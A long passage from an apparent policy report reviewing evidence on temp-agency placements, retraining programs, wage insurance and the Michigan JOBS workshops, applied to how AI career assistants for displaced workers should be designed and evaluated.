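The temporary-help jobs seem to have replaced better work. In the first year, an agency placement raised earnings from agency jobs by $1,042 but lowered earnings from direct-hire jobs by $1,470. It also made people more likely to work for several employers in the same quarter and less likely to have just one. Agencies placed many people in production jobs, but the kind of work does not explain these results, because direct-hire production jobs raised later earnings and agency jobs outside production did not.

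Autor and Houseman suggest that the contractors' clients could easily have found agency jobs without help, whereas direct-hire jobs were scarce. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant adds little when it sends someone to an opening they would have found on their own, even if they get the job.

Autor and Houseman also ran a simpler analysis, which would have missed these findings. They compared people who got agency or direct-hire jobs with people who found no work in the program, adjusting for age, race and work history. Agency workers earned $407 more per quarter, and direct-hire workers earned $514 more. By this comparison, an agency job looks almost as good as a direct-hire job and much better than none. Several studies in the United States and Europe had used similar comparisons and concluded that agency jobs helped people into stable work.

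One possible explanation is that those methods did not fully account for workers' skill and motivation. Another is that the two approaches measure effects on different people. The rotation measures the effect on people whose job depended on which contractor they got, probably people with few contacts of their own. Agency jobs could still help workers who choose them for their own reasons.

The effects also varied among participants in ways the averages don't show. Autor, Houseman and Kerr (2017), in *The Effect of Work First Job Placements on the Distribution of Earnings*, estimated the effects at different points in the earnings distribution. Neither direct-hire nor temporary-help placements made a significant difference at the bottom. Higher up, direct-hire placements brought sizable gains to over half of participants, while temporary-help placements brought losses toward the top. Perhaps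 people at the bottom had problems that a job offer could not solve, such as poor health or unreliable child care, and the agency jobs did most damage to people who would otherwise have found steady work. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

### If every placement counts as a success

A developer who scores an assistant by the number of users who find jobs would count Detroit's temporary-help and direct-hire jobs equally. If the score also included starting pay, the temporary-help jobs would score higher. Adding 40 temporary-help placements to 80 direct-hire ones would raise the placement count by 50 percent but, based on the Detroit estimates, lower users' combined earnings by about $9,400 a quarter.

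An average can hide the same problem. When Autor and Houseman combined agency and direct-hire jobs, placements overall raised earnings by $248 a quarter. That figure is correct, but a contractor who relied on it might have made more agency placements, wrongly believing they helped. Riverside's encouragement to take low-paid jobs doesn't contradict the Detroit results, since a badly paid job can still last, and first-week pay is a poor predictor of whether someone will be working a year later.

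The scoring rule matters more for software than for the contractors. A contractor's staff could see that the same people kept coming back, and some contractors told Autor and Houseman that they had reduced agency placements. An assistant that learns from recorded hires would not have information about people coming back unless its developers supplied it. If agencies hire faster than other employers and post more openings, the assistant would learn to recommend them more often.

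### How far this applies to displaced workers

These estimates all come from welfare recipients, not people who had lost steady careers. In Detroit, 94 percent of participants were women, their average age was 30, and at least 37 percent had not finished high school. Over the previous eight quarters, they had worked in about half and earned an average of $1,149 a quarter. A claims processor like Ruth has a long work history and much more to lose. She probably has former colleagues to call and may be drawing unemployment benefits. Participants also risked sanctions if they found no work, while an assistant's users would not.

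It is hard to predict how these differences would change the results. A displaced worker may gain less from help in finding a direct-hire job, because more employers would hire them without it. An agency job might hurt them more if it takes up the weeks in which they would have found work like their old job, or less if the temporary assignment lets them show an employer their specialist skills. The dollar figures therefore shouldn't be used to forecast how much an assistant would help displaced workers. The GAIN results also concern basic education, which most experienced workers don't need.

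The measurement problem does carry over to AI assistants. Like the contractors, developers will know little about how placements turn out unless they collect later data, and they also need a measure of placement quality.

### Measures of match quality

Four measures are practical for large numbers of people: whether they are employed in later quarters, whether they still have the same employer, how many hours they work, and how their pay compares with pay in their previous job. Each should cover everyone the assistant advised, including those who found no job.

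Employment in later quarters is the easiest measure to collect, because state wage records already contain it. In Detroit, it alone would have distinguished the two kinds of job. But a single paid shift counts as a quarter of employment, and Michigan's records leave out self-employed people and federal and state employees. The measure also counts a job as a full success even if the worker hates it and is trying to leave.

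Staying with the same employer is one measure of stability, which was central to the Detroit results. Of the $493 a quarter that a direct-hire placement added, $398 came from the longest job the person held, but only $213 came from the job in which the contractor had placed them. More than half the gain came from other jobs, some of which the placement presumably helped people get. If evaluators checked only whether people still had the original job, they would miss that part of the gain and count a move to a better employer as a failure. They could also mistake agency workers' jobs for stable ones, because these workers keep the same formal employer as they move between companies. It would be better to record any gap between jobs and whether pay rose or fell after a move.

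Hours matter because most of the lasting earnings loss among low-wage displaced workers comes from working less. Hours several quarters after hire are more useful than hours at the time of hire, which would have favored Detroit's agency jobs. Administrative data on hours can be poor, as they were in Rhode Island, so an assistant may have to ask its users. Total hours also don't show the schedule, such as whether a 40-hour job would get Ruth home by six.

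Pay compared with the previous job is the most natural measure for displaced workers, but it works less well for people who had no steady job, like most of Detroit's participants. It can also set the target too low, because many workers' earnings fall before they lose the job, as they did in Pennsylvania. Hourly pay leaves out health insurance, pensions and commuting costs.

The timing of these checks should depend on the advice. In Detroit, the benefit of agency jobs had disappeared by the second quarter, so a check after six months would have shown this. In California, the advantage of finding work quickly lasted for years. An assistant that mainly suggests openings could therefore learn a good deal from two or three follow-ups in the first year, but one that also advises on whether to go back to school needs a much longer record.

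Even a good measure of match quality doesn't show how much of the outcome the assistant caused. Researchers could estimate impact in Detroit because the rotation sent similar people to different contractors. A developer could similarly assign new users at random to two versions of the assistant, one that ranks openings by the chance of a quick hire and another that ranks them by how long people tend to stay, and compare the two groups' earnings in later quarters.

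## Retraining and later earnings: Trade Adjustment Assistance, federal training grants and sector programs

A full-time course usually costs workers money at first, because they work less and look for jobs less while training. Fewer of them are employed than if they had skipped the course, which economists call the lock-in effect. This effect makes training look like a failure in any evaluation that ends early, but the lost earnings are real, and some courses never raise later earnings enough to make up for them.

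### How long a course takes to pay for itself

Suppose someone who could earn $3,000 a month spends six months on a full-time course instead. The course costs them $18,000 in pay, even if the fees are covered. If it then raises their pay by $250 a month, they need six years of work to recover the money:

$$\frac{6 \text{ months} \times \$3{,}000}{\$250 \text{ a month}} = 72 \text{ months}$$

An evaluator who checked a year after the course began would find six months without pay followed by six months of slightly higher pay, a net loss of $16,500. The course would have to double the person's pay to break even by then. Practically every six-month course would therefore fail a twelve-month test, and every full-time course that lasts a year would fail it however much it raised pay afterward.

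The cost is $18,000 only if the person could have started work at once. If finding a job would have taken four months anyway, the course costs them only two months' pay, or $6,000, and the gain repays it in 24 months. But the gain can also fade. If the $250 a month shrank steadily to nothing over ten years, it would add up to $15,000, too little to cover the $18,000.

Evaluations of real programs show a similar delay. Card, Kluve and Weber (2015), in *What Works?*, collected 857 estimates from 207 studies of programs for jobseekers. For the studies that measured employment, these are the average effects on the share of participants in work, in percentage points:

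| Time since the program ended | Training | Job search assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| One to two years | +6.6 | +2.0 |
| More than two years | +6.7 | +1.1 |

The table counts time from the end of the program, so it leaves out the months people spent in training. Even so, the early gains from training are small, which Card and colleagues attribute to participants putting off their job search.

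The comparison between training and job search assistance is weaker than it looks, because the job search figures come from only 16, 13 and 7 estimates and the programs served different people in different countries. When Card and colleagues adjusted for differences in participants and studies, the overall gap between the two nearly disappeared. The rise in training's effects over time is better established, because it also appeared when they followed the same training programs from the first year to the second. Across all types of program, effects were larger for the long-term unemployed, consistent with the break-even arithmetic, and smaller for older workers.

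### Trade Adjustment Assistance: two studies, opposite results

Trade Adjustment Assistance is a US program for people who lost their jobs to imports or offshoring. When the studies below were done, it paid for up to two years of training and provided a weekly income after regular unemployment benefits ran out. Two evaluations reached opposite conclusions about its effect on earnings.

The law entitles every eligible worker to Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), so the federal evaluators could not assign people to it at random. Instead, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants in 26 states with other manufacturing workers who had claimed unemployment benefits in the same areas, matched on past pay, age, schooling, health, years in the old job and other characteristics. Participants spent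 an average of 49 weeks in education or training, compared with 6 weeks for the comparison group, and 51 percent earned a credential, compared with 21 percent. Yet in the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group.

Younger participants fell furthest behind at first, but their shortfall was no longer statistically significant from the middle of the third year, while older participants were still behind at the end of the fourth. Only 37 percent of people who had trained for a particular occupation were working in it. The share was above half for those who trained as health practitioners and about a third for those who trained for office work.

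*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) relies on how the Department of Labor handled applications for Trade Adjustment Assistance. Workers, unions or companies had to file a petition for each group of laid-off workers, and an investigator decided whether trade had caused the layoffs. Supervisors assigned petitions largely by workload, and some investigators approved far more than others.

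Hyman could therefore compare workers much as Autor and Houseman had compared Detroit's welfare-to-work participants, using differences between investigators instead of contractors. He estimated that an investigator with an approval rate 10 percentage points higher raised a worker's chance of approval by about 6 points, for reasons unrelated to the worker.

Hyman linked the petitions to earnings records for about 300,000 workers. Approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than they would have otherwise. About two-thirds of the gain came from working more and the rest from higher pay. The yearly gain shrank to nothing by the tenth year. It did not shrink in states where participants trained for longer, which suggests that skills from shorter courses went out of date, though those states may have differed in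 other ways.

Bad timing explains part of the disagreement. The workers in the federal evaluation lost their jobs around 2005 and 2006, and many finished training in the middle of the Great Recession. Most of the comparison workers had returned to work earlier, when jobs were easier to find. Card and colleagues found that programs did best when people enrolled in a downturn and finished in a recovery, and many of these trainees did the reverse. The shorter follow-up matters less, because Hyman's estimated gains appeared soon after training, well before the end of the fourth year.

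The two studies also accounted for differences between workers in different ways. When Hyman simply compared approved workers with rejected ones, the approved workers earned $964 a year less, and the federal study also found a loss. He found a gain only when he used the differences between investigators. People whose jobs moved abroad probably had worse prospects to begin with, in ways that the federal study's matching on pay and schooling would miss, so Hyman's evidence on whether the program helped is more convincing.

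The size of the gain is less certain. Hyman's method measures the effect of approval, but he cites an estimate that only 25 to 45 percent of eligible workers used the program. If the whole $50,000 average came from them, each would have gained over $110,000 in ten years, a large gain for people who had earned about $27,000 a year. The $50,000 estimate also applies only to borderline petitions, where the choice of investigator affected approval, and not to workers whose jobs had clearly gone abroad.

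Hyman estimates that the training's annual return is almost 50 percent for the worker, whose only cost is lost pay. The return falls to between 0 and 9 percent under most of his assumptions when the public cost of training and benefits is included. An assistant that serves the worker could therefore reasonably recommend a course that the agency funding the course would reject.

### Sector programs

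Workers in Trade Adjustment Assistance chose their own courses, and most did not end up in the occupation they had trained for. In sector programs, the provider picks an industry with openings and decent pay, asks employers there what they need, and trains people for those jobs. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials of several such programs for low-wage workers, including WorkAdvance, Year Up and Project QUEST. The programs raised earnings by roughly 10 to 40 percent after training, largely by getting people into better-paid industries and occupations.

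Providers screened applicants for basic skills and motivation before random assignment. Both groups passed the same screening, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it limits who can expect these gains. An assistant that quoted the average result to everyone would mislead people who wouldn't be admitted or would struggle to finish.

The trials tested whole packages, so they can't separate the effects of screening, employer ties, technical training and personal support. These parts probably depend on one another, because employers will hire a provider's graduates as long as they trust its judgment, and screening helps it keep that trust. Providers in WorkAdvance followed the same model but got different results. Per Scholas, which trained people for computer support jobs in New York, produced the largest earnings gains, while another provider produced no clear gain. Recommendations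 should therefore be based on the particular provider's record, not just the type of program.

The longest follow-ups show that retraining can take years to raise earnings. Project QUEST, in San Antonio, supported people through college courses, mostly for healthcare jobs. Roder and Elliott's *Nine Year Gains* (2019) reports that participants earned less than the control group in the first year, when many were studying, but about $5,000 a year more by the ninth. The trial was small, and most displaced workers start from higher pay than its participants did.

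### Retraining workers from AI-exposed occupations

The evidence so far concerns factory workers and people on low wages. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, a New York Fed study by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), covers the workers most similar to those now asking chatbots whether to retrain. It examines training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main US law that funds job training, and its predecessor. The researchers began with more than 1.6 million periods of training between 2012 and 2023 and kept 108,215 after dropping records without occupation codes or complete earnings.

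The exposure score comes from a 2018 study in which people rated how suitable each of an occupation's tasks was for machine learning. Occupations above the median count as highly exposed. The most common former jobs among the most exposed trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. "AI-exposed" therefore means that software could do much of the work, whether or not the job involves using or building AI.

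For each trainee, the researchers searched over 29 million records for a similar person who had received job search assistance but no training. The two had to have left their programs in the same year and come from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of the exposure scale. Among the people who met those conditions, a formula chose the closest match on sex, age, race, schooling, income, benefit receipt, location and a few other characteristics.

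The formula did not use earlier earnings, so they could serve as a check on the matching. In the three quarters before the program, average earnings in the matched groups differed by less than $100 a quarter. If the trainees had been on a better path than their matches, a larger gap would probably have appeared in those quarters.

The table gives average quarterly earnings before the program and the gain over matched workers in the three quarters after it, in 2010 dollars.

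| Group of trainees | Earnings before | Gain per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Came from a highly exposed occupation | $10,949 | +$1,466 |
| Came from a less exposed occupation | $9,680 | +$1,945 |
| Aimed for a highly exposed occupation | $11,530 | +$1,039 |
| Aimed for a less exposed occupation | $9,340 | +$2,272 |

Trainees who had left highly exposed jobs gained about 13 percent of their earlier pay, and the estimate is precise. Hyman and colleagues estimate that people who trained for highly exposed occupations gained 29 percent less than those who had left them ($1,039 compared with $1,466). The two groups overlap because many people left one exposed occupation and trained for another.

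Comparing people who aimed for exposed work with people who aimed for less exposed work gives a larger gap, 54 percent. But the first group had earned more beforehand and may have differed in other ways that affected how much they could gain. Neither figure is an estimate of how much a former office clerk would lose by choosing bookkeeping over nursing.

In the study's examples, former customer service representatives often went into physical work such as truck driving, nursing assistants raised their pay by qualifying as registered nurses, and paralegals moved into jobs such as insurance claims clerk. The claims clerk job is close to the one that Ruth, the claims processor in the earlier example, has just lost.

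Hyman and colleagues also estimate that between 25 and 40 percent of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that people who leave them and retrain move into work that pays more and is at least as exposed to AI, generally compared with the people they were matched to. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if training had no effect on pay or exposure, a trainee would have higher pay than a similar person about half the time, higher exposure about half the time, and both about a quarter of the time.

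A caseworker has to approve each person for training, which Hyman and colleagues argue makes admission partly a matter of chance. But caseworkers may favor applicants they expect to succeed, and people who sign up for a long course may be more determined than those who ask only for job leads. Matching people who had similar earnings for three calendar quarters doesn't rule out either possibility, because determination may not affect earnings until a person has lost a job.

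Comparing groups of trainees with each other removes any bias that affects them equally, so the ranking of occupations by earnings gain is somewhat more reliable than the estimated size of each gain. The ranking could still be biased if the people who chose nursing were more determined than those who chose office work.

The main analysis also includes only people with earnings in all six quarters of available data, so it drops trainees who failed to find work. Including quarters with no earnings barely changed the results.

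A more serious problem for anyone giving advice is that the data do not include earnings during the program, so the study cannot measure the lock-in effect. Trainees from highly exposed occupations stayed enrolled for an average of 1.9 quarters longer than their matches. If they gave up all their earlier pay for that extra time, they lost about $20,800, and at $1,466 a quarter they would need three and a half years to earn it back. Some worked while they trained and so lost less. But the study follows people for only three quarters after the program, in which the gain adds up to about $4,400, so it cannot show whether the average course paid off.

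Most of the gains came from the latest years in the data, when employers were short of workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate counts for more when firms have to consider people they would normally turn down. The shortage may end before a trainee finishes a course. The data also end in 2023, before many employers had reorganized work around chatbots. In the earlier years, the exposure score mostly reflects older kinds of office automation.

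Nobody can be sure which occupations will be safer by the time a course ends. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) compared leading projections of AI exposure and found considerable disagreement. When they averaged five of the projections, including their own, healthcare practice offered the best combination of higher pay and lower exposure. An assistant that relied on a single score could steer people away from an occupation that is safe according to other projections, so it would do better to consult several and tell the worker when they conflict.

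### Wage insurance: paying people to go back sooner

Wage insurance is an alternative to training that pays workers who take a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages. Congress added a version to Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2002 for workers aged 50 and over, partly because training might not pay off before they retired. It covered up to half the difference for up to two years, with a $10,000 limit.

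Ruth is 46, so she would be too young for wage insurance. The $19 warehouse job would pay $7 an hour less than her old job. If she were 50 and otherwise qualified, wage insurance would add $3.50 an hour, or $7,000 over a year of full-time work, and she would reach the limit after about 17 months.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive, in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, tested wage insurance by comparing workers on either side of the age cutoff for eligibility. People just above and just below the cutoff should be alike in most respects, so a jump in later earnings there is probably due to eligibility. Eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the first two years and earned more over the long run, mostly because they spent less time out of work. Their 2024 summary, *Wage Insurance*, reports that the government gained money overall because it paid less in other benefits and collected tax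 on the extra earnings.

The wage insurance evidence is the strongest for a quick return to work among older displaced workers, and it fits the finding by Fallick and colleagues that long spells without work go with larger losses. It doesn't show that advising people to take lower-paid jobs would have the same effect, because workers with wage insurance received money to offset part of the pay cut and could still turn down a job they thought had no prospects.

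In the federal evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance, older participants still earned less than the comparison group four years after losing their jobs, while wage insurance seems to have helped people of about that age. Workers weren't randomly assigned to one or the other, so these results can't show which is better. An assistant should at least check whether an older user qualifies for wage insurance before suggesting a long course.

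### When an assistant should recommend training

Training makes sense when the worker can expect to earn more from it, over the years the gain is likely to last, than from the best realistic alternative. This calculation depends heavily on the chance that the course leads to the job it advertises. For Ruth's surgical technologist course, the assumed chance was 80 percent. In the federal evaluation, a little over half of the people who trained as health practitioners were working in that field, although many of the trainees were looking for work during a recession.

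With a 50 percent chance, the course would still bring her $22,000 more than the warehouse over five years, but $28,000 less than the billing office. The course is worth recommending if the warehouse is her only other option, but not if she can get the office job, so an assistant needs to ask about her other offers before advising her.

Before recommending a course, it would need to find out from the provider:

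- how many hours a week the course takes, and whether people can work while they study
- what share of those who start it finish
- what share of those who start it are working in the occupation a year or two later, and at what pay
- which local employers hire its graduates, and whether they recognize the certificate.

Graduates' average pay is a weak guide by itself, since a course that admits only strong applicants will have well-paid graduates whatever it teaches. The best evidence is a trial, followed by a comparison with similar people who did not enroll. Few courses will have either, so an assistant should usually discount the advertised gain and check whether the course would still be worth its cost if the gain were half as large.

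The assistant needs to ask the worker which jobs they could get now and how soon, how many more years they expect to work, and how they will pay their bills during the course. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recommends pairing compensation with help to adjust. For an individual, that means finding income support before enrolling. Someone with two months of savings who starts a year-long course may have to drop out, and would then bear most of the cost without getting the qualification.

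Someone who has searched for months without an offer has less to lose from training than someone with a good offer. When there are no figures on what happens to a course's students, a short or part-time course is the safer suggestion, because the person can keep working or looking for work and loses less if the course doesn't help. For a long course without such figures, the assistant should say that it can't tell whether the course would pay off.

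## Wellbeing: the Michigan JOBS workshops and goal-setting coaching

Required meetings, job placements and training courses aim to get people into work or raise their pay. In the 1980s, psychologists at the University of Michigan developed a program called JOBS that also aimed to prevent the depression that can follow a job loss. It taught recently unemployed people how to look for work and tried to keep up their morale while they looked. A chatbot does something similar when it rehearses an interview with someone who has just been turned down for a job.

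### How the workshops worked

*Impact of the JOBS Intervention on Unemployed Workers* (Vinokur, Price and Schul, 1995) describes the version tested in 1991, known as JOBS II. Groups of 12 to 22 people met for four hours on five mornings in one week. They practiced describing their skills, finding leads through people they knew, contacting employers, writing applications and interviewing. A man and a woman trained each group. The trainers were themselves unemployed social workers, educational counselors or high school teachers, and had about 240 hours of training.

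The workshops were designed to keep people searching by building their confidence and preparing them for rejection. People who believe they can search well will search harder, so participants practiced each task in front of a supportive group. The psychologists call the preparation for rejection inoculation against setbacks. Most applications fail, and someone who has already thought about how to respond is less likely to give up after several refusals.

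An earlier trial in 1986 used a longer version, with eight sessions over two weeks. *Long-term follow-up and benefit-cost analysis of the Jobs Program* reports that participants' gains in monthly earnings and employment lasted at least two and a half years. The researchers later reanalyzed the data and found that the mental health benefits had gone mainly to people who started with more depressive symptoms, more money worries and less assertiveness. JOBS II tested whether the researchers could identify such people in advance.

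### Screening for the risk of depression

Recruiters approached people in four Michigan unemployment offices and selected jobseekers who had been out of work for 13 weeks or less. A questionnaire gave each person a risk score:

$$\text{risk} = 0.622\,D + 0.134\,F - 0.098\,A$$

Here $D$ is the average answer to 11 questions about depressive symptoms, $F$ the average for three questions about financial strain, and $A$ the average for four about assertiveness, all on scales from 1 to 5. A score of 1.38 or more counted as high risk. Someone with a financial strain of 3.5 and an assertiveness of 3 would reach that score with a depression average of about 1.9, well short of clinical depression. About a quarter of jobseekers met this cutoff, and the researchers recruited extra people from this group until it made up roughly 40 percent of the sample.

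Researchers in the Michigan JOBS trial excluded 520 people whose answers already suggested clinical depression and mailed them a list of mental health services. The trial therefore provides no evidence that a job search workshop helps people who are seriously ill. An assistant that detects signs of serious depression should likewise direct the person to professional care.

The researchers randomly invited 1,249 people to the workshop and mailed the other 552 a short booklet on job search. People who attended at least four sessions received $20, but 46 percent of those invited never came. Nobody risked losing benefits by staying away, so any gain came from the help itself, which the trials of mandatory meetings could not show.

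### Who gained in the first six months

| | Low risk, invited | Low risk, booklet | High risk, invited | High risk, booklet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working 20 or more hours a week after 2 months | 40% | 35% | 44% | 35% |
| Working 20 or more hours a week after 6 months | 63% | 67% | 62% | 54% |
| Average monthly pay after 2 months | $733 | $626 | $720 | $513 |
| Average monthly pay after 6 months | $1,147 | $1,192 | $1,098 | $828 |

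After two months, people invited to the workshop were more likely to be working than those who got only the booklet, in both the high-risk and low-risk groups. By six months, the low-risk people who got only the booklet had caught up, but invited high-risk people were still 8 percentage points more likely to be working than high-risk people who weren't invited. Invited high-risk people also had fewer depressive symptoms, by about 0.2 standard deviations at both follow-ups. Among low-risk people, the workshop made no significant difference to depression at either follow-up.

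Spouses and close friends filled in questionnaires too, and they also reported less distress and better day-to-day functioning among high-risk people invited to the workshop. This makes it less likely that participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

All of these are intention-to-treat effects, and Vinokur and colleagues estimate that the effects on people who attended were nearly twice as large.

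The trial only partly supports the idea that the workshops worked by raising confidence. The researchers combined confidence in job search, self-esteem and a sense of control over events into a measure called mastery. The invitation raised mastery by about 0.2 standard deviations in both risk groups, but at six months only the high-risk group still had higher employment and less depression than its controls. Perhaps low-risk people would have found work anyway and had little depression to prevent. The trial also can't separate the effects of the rehearsal, the preparation for setbacks, the trainers and the company of other jobseekers, so a developer who copies one of these parts can't assume that it will work alone.

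The trial excluded 1,159 people who had a preference between the workshop and the self-guided booklet, most of whom preferred the booklet. Many jobseekers would apparently rather work alone, which an app makes easy. But among high-risk participants, those given the booklet did worse than those assigned to the workshop. A chatbot offers more than the booklet's three pages of tips, but whether it could replace a group is an open question.

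### Two years later

*Two Years After a Job Loss* (Vinokur, Schul and colleagues, 2000) followed up 79 percent of the participants. Those invited to the workshop were more likely to be working at least 20 hours a week, had worked more full-time months in the past year and had higher monthly incomes. They also had fewer depressive symptoms, and fewer had had a probable episode of major depression in the past year.

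But their hourly pay was no higher, and the invitation had no effect on job satisfaction, stability or fringe benefits. The extra income came from more work rather than better jobs. The 1986 trial had also improved job quality. The researchers suspect the economy explains the difference, since participants in the 1986 trial were looking for work during a recovery and those in the second trial during a slump. That is plausible, but two trials aren't enough to establish it.

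The risk score also no longer predicted larger gains. Instead, the workshop reduced depression most among people who had started with low mastery, and increased working hours most among those who had started with little motivation to search. Vinokur and colleagues suggest that mastery is the better long-term guide because it is more stable. Mastery at the start correlated 0.62 with mastery two years later, compared with 0.36 for depressive symptoms. The researchers had predicted both patterns, but they tested several others too, so the exact profile of those who gain most is less certain than the general finding that the workshop helped people who were struggling.

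An assistant should therefore be careful about using one questionnaire to decide who needs support, and should not assume that everyone needs it. Stolove, Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno (2017) tracked depression in 500 adults from four years before a job loss to four years after. They classed 72 percent as resilient, 10 percent as newly depressed and 9 percent as depressed throughout. In the remaining 9 percent, depression eased.

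### The workshops in Finland

*The Työhön Job Search Program in Finland* (Vuori, Silvonen and colleagues, 2002) tested the workshops in harder conditions. The researchers randomly invited half of 1,261 jobseekers to a version that closely followed the Michigan design. Half of the participants had been unemployed for five months or more, and jobs were scarce. Most could draw benefits linked to their old pay for almost two years, so they were under less financial pressure to take the first offer.

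Six months later, 34 percent of those invited and 32 percent of the others had unsubsidized jobs or their own business, a difference that chance could easily explain. The workshop also had no significant effect on pay, job satisfaction or depressive symptoms. But those invited had about one and a half times the odds of holding a permanent job, and they reported slightly less distress. An evaluation that only counted people in work would have missed these benefits.

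As in Michigan, distress fell most among people who started with more depressive symptoms. The employment gains went mainly to people who had been out of work for three to twelve months. Vuori and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that the recently unemployed still felt secure and that employers were wary of people out of work for more than a year. The participants were better educated than other local jobseekers, and most were women, so the results may not apply to everyone who uses an employment office.

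In another Finnish trial, the effects of group job-search workshops depended on how the workshops were designed. *Long-Term Effects of Research-Based and Practice-Based Job Search Interventions* used official records to follow 1,013 unemployed people for three years. Only workshops based on the Michigan method had lasting benefits, and only for people at risk of depression. Workshops that practitioners had put together in other ways seemed to reduce employment.

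### Coaching built on goals

Several US programs have offered people on low incomes coaching in which they choose their own goals. Coaches help participants set these goals, make plans and work on self-regulation skills, such as getting organized, starting a task and persisting with it. The theory is that people often know what they need to do but struggle to do it.

ACF's *Evaluation of Employment Coaching for Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* describes randomized trials of four such programs, run for the Administration for Children and Families, a US government agency. Mathematica's *Employment Coaching Programs Short-Term Impacts Briefs* report what had happened 9 or 12 months after people enrolled:

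- FaDSS, for families on cash welfare in Iowa, improved participants' ability to set and reach goals and reduced economic hardship. Earnings that participants reported themselves probably rose slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant, and earnings in state records did not change.
- Goal4 It!, which replaced ordinary case management for welfare recipients in a Colorado county, improved neither goal-setting skills nor hardship. Its earnings results were like those of FaDSS.
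- LIFT, run by a nonprofit in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, had no effect on goal-setting skills or hardship and probably none on earnings.
- MyGoals, for people with housing subsidies in Baltimore and Houston, improved goal-setting skills and probably had a small positive effect on earnings.

*Emerging Lessons from the MyGoals for Employment Success Program* (Castells, Riccio and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that combined coaching in these skills with financial incentives, so even a clear gain could not be credited to the coaching alone.

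The two programs that improved goal-setting skills did not show a clear gain in earnings within a year. Better planning may take longer to raise earnings, and many participants were still meeting their coaches at that point. The evaluation also measures outcomes at 21 months and at four to five years, which will be a fairer test. Earlier studies are somewhat encouraging. *Employment Coaching* (Cattell and Rotz, 2021) averages the results of 14 interventions that used coaching and reports gains of $696 a year in the short term and $639 in the longer term. Some of these interventions may have offered other help alongside the coaching.

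The contrast with JOBS does not prove that practicing job search works better than setting goals, because the programs served different people and had different control groups. JOBS participants had been working weeks earlier, while the coaching programs served parents on welfare and tenants with housing subsidies, who may have lacked child care or recent work experience. Still, interview practice would probably help someone just out of a steady job more than lessons in planning, unless they say that planning is the problem.

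In the MyGoals coaching trial, coaches were meant to work out goals together with participants, but Abt Global's *MyGoals for Employment Success* reports that some coaches struggled to do this. A language model that offers a ready-made plan in its first reply also skips working out goals with the user, who may then accept a goal they would not have chosen themselves.

### When work and wellbeing pull apart

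A developer who valued wellbeing only because it helps people find work could measure employment alone. The evidence that wellbeing helps people find work is mixed. Vinokur and colleagues cite a study of laid-off autoworkers in which the more depressed workers stayed unemployed longer, but in their own sample, depressive symptoms at the start did not predict work two years later. Stolove and colleagues also found no significant difference in reemployment between their four groups after two years, although a link could take longer to appear.

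The effect of work on mental health is better established than the reverse. Sterud and colleagues' pooled studies found that symptoms fell after people returned to work, and some of the benefit of JOBS seems to have come the same way. When the JOBS researchers controlled for whether people were working at two years, the effect on depression weakened slightly, but the effect on day-to-day functioning remained significant. Employment on one date is a crude measure of work over two years, so work may explain more of the benefit than this analysis could detect. Even so, the analysis doesn't suggest that the benefit came only from getting a job.

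Distress can also outlast unemployment. In a study reported by MDedge, a medical news site, depression and a sense of lost control were still evident six months and two years after a job loss, when 60 and 71 percent of participants, respectively, were working again. These findings cover the whole group, so some of the distress must have been among people still out of work. But they show why an assistant shouldn't treat a hire as proof that someone has recovered.

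Suppose Ruth, the claims processor, takes the warehouse job at $19 an hour. A month later she can pay her bills, but she sleeps badly and dreads each shift. The assistant would do better to ask her what is wrong than to count her reemployment as a success. If she dislikes the work itself, she could keep looking while she has a paycheck, since quitting would bring back the money worries and risk another long spell out of work. If she misses her colleagues and using a skill she spent years learning, moving to a different warehouse won't help.

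Conversely, an assistant could reduce a person's stress by suggesting fewer applications and more rest, and the person might feel better for a month while their savings ran down. A break is the right advice for some people, but an assistant that aimed only to improve mood couldn't tell when the break had become too expensive. Assistants should therefore track both work and wellbeing, and where they conflict, explain the trade-off and let the worker decide.

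### Measures and when to use them

The JOBS trials show that short questionnaires can measure wellbeing at a reasonable cost. These four cover most of what an assistant's developers would need:

- Depressive symptoms. JOBS II used 11 questions from the Hopkins Symptom Checklist, which ask how much symptoms such as feeling blue or crying easily have bothered the person in the past two weeks.
- General distress. The Finnish trial used the 12-question General Health Questionnaire, which covers concentration, sleep, worry and enjoyment of daily life.
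- Financial strain. Three questions in JOBS II asked how hard it was to live on the household's income and whether the person expected hardship or a lower standard of living in the next two months.
- Life satisfaction. One common version asks people to rate their life as a whole from 0 to 10. It picks up things that a list of symptoms misses, such as whether a new job leaves time for family.

Financial strain should be scored separately because it can change independently of mood, as it did for Ruth, and without any change in earnings. FaDSS reduced hardship even though state records showed no rise in pay, so an evaluation based only on wages would have missed the improvement.

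The first measurement has to come before the assistant gives any advice. The JOBS II schedule of two months, six months and two years is a sensible model for later measurements. Low-risk people appeared to benefit at two months but not at six, so a single early check would have been misleading. Dates should count from the job loss, or from random assignment soon after it, because distress changes with time since the job loss. Vuori and colleagues cite studies in which distress was worst around the time of the job loss and then eased, and a Swedish study in which it rose again as people approached a year without work. Many users who feel better after two months would therefore have felt better without the assistant.

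People who stop answering surveys can also skew the results. In JOBS II, those who had dropped out by the two-year survey had lower incomes and more financial strain than those who stayed. Offering a $12 bonus to people who had not replied raised the response rate by about 14 percent. An assistant that surveys only its active users would miss similar people, along with everyone who stopped using it because it didn't help.

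### Comfort now and wellbeing later

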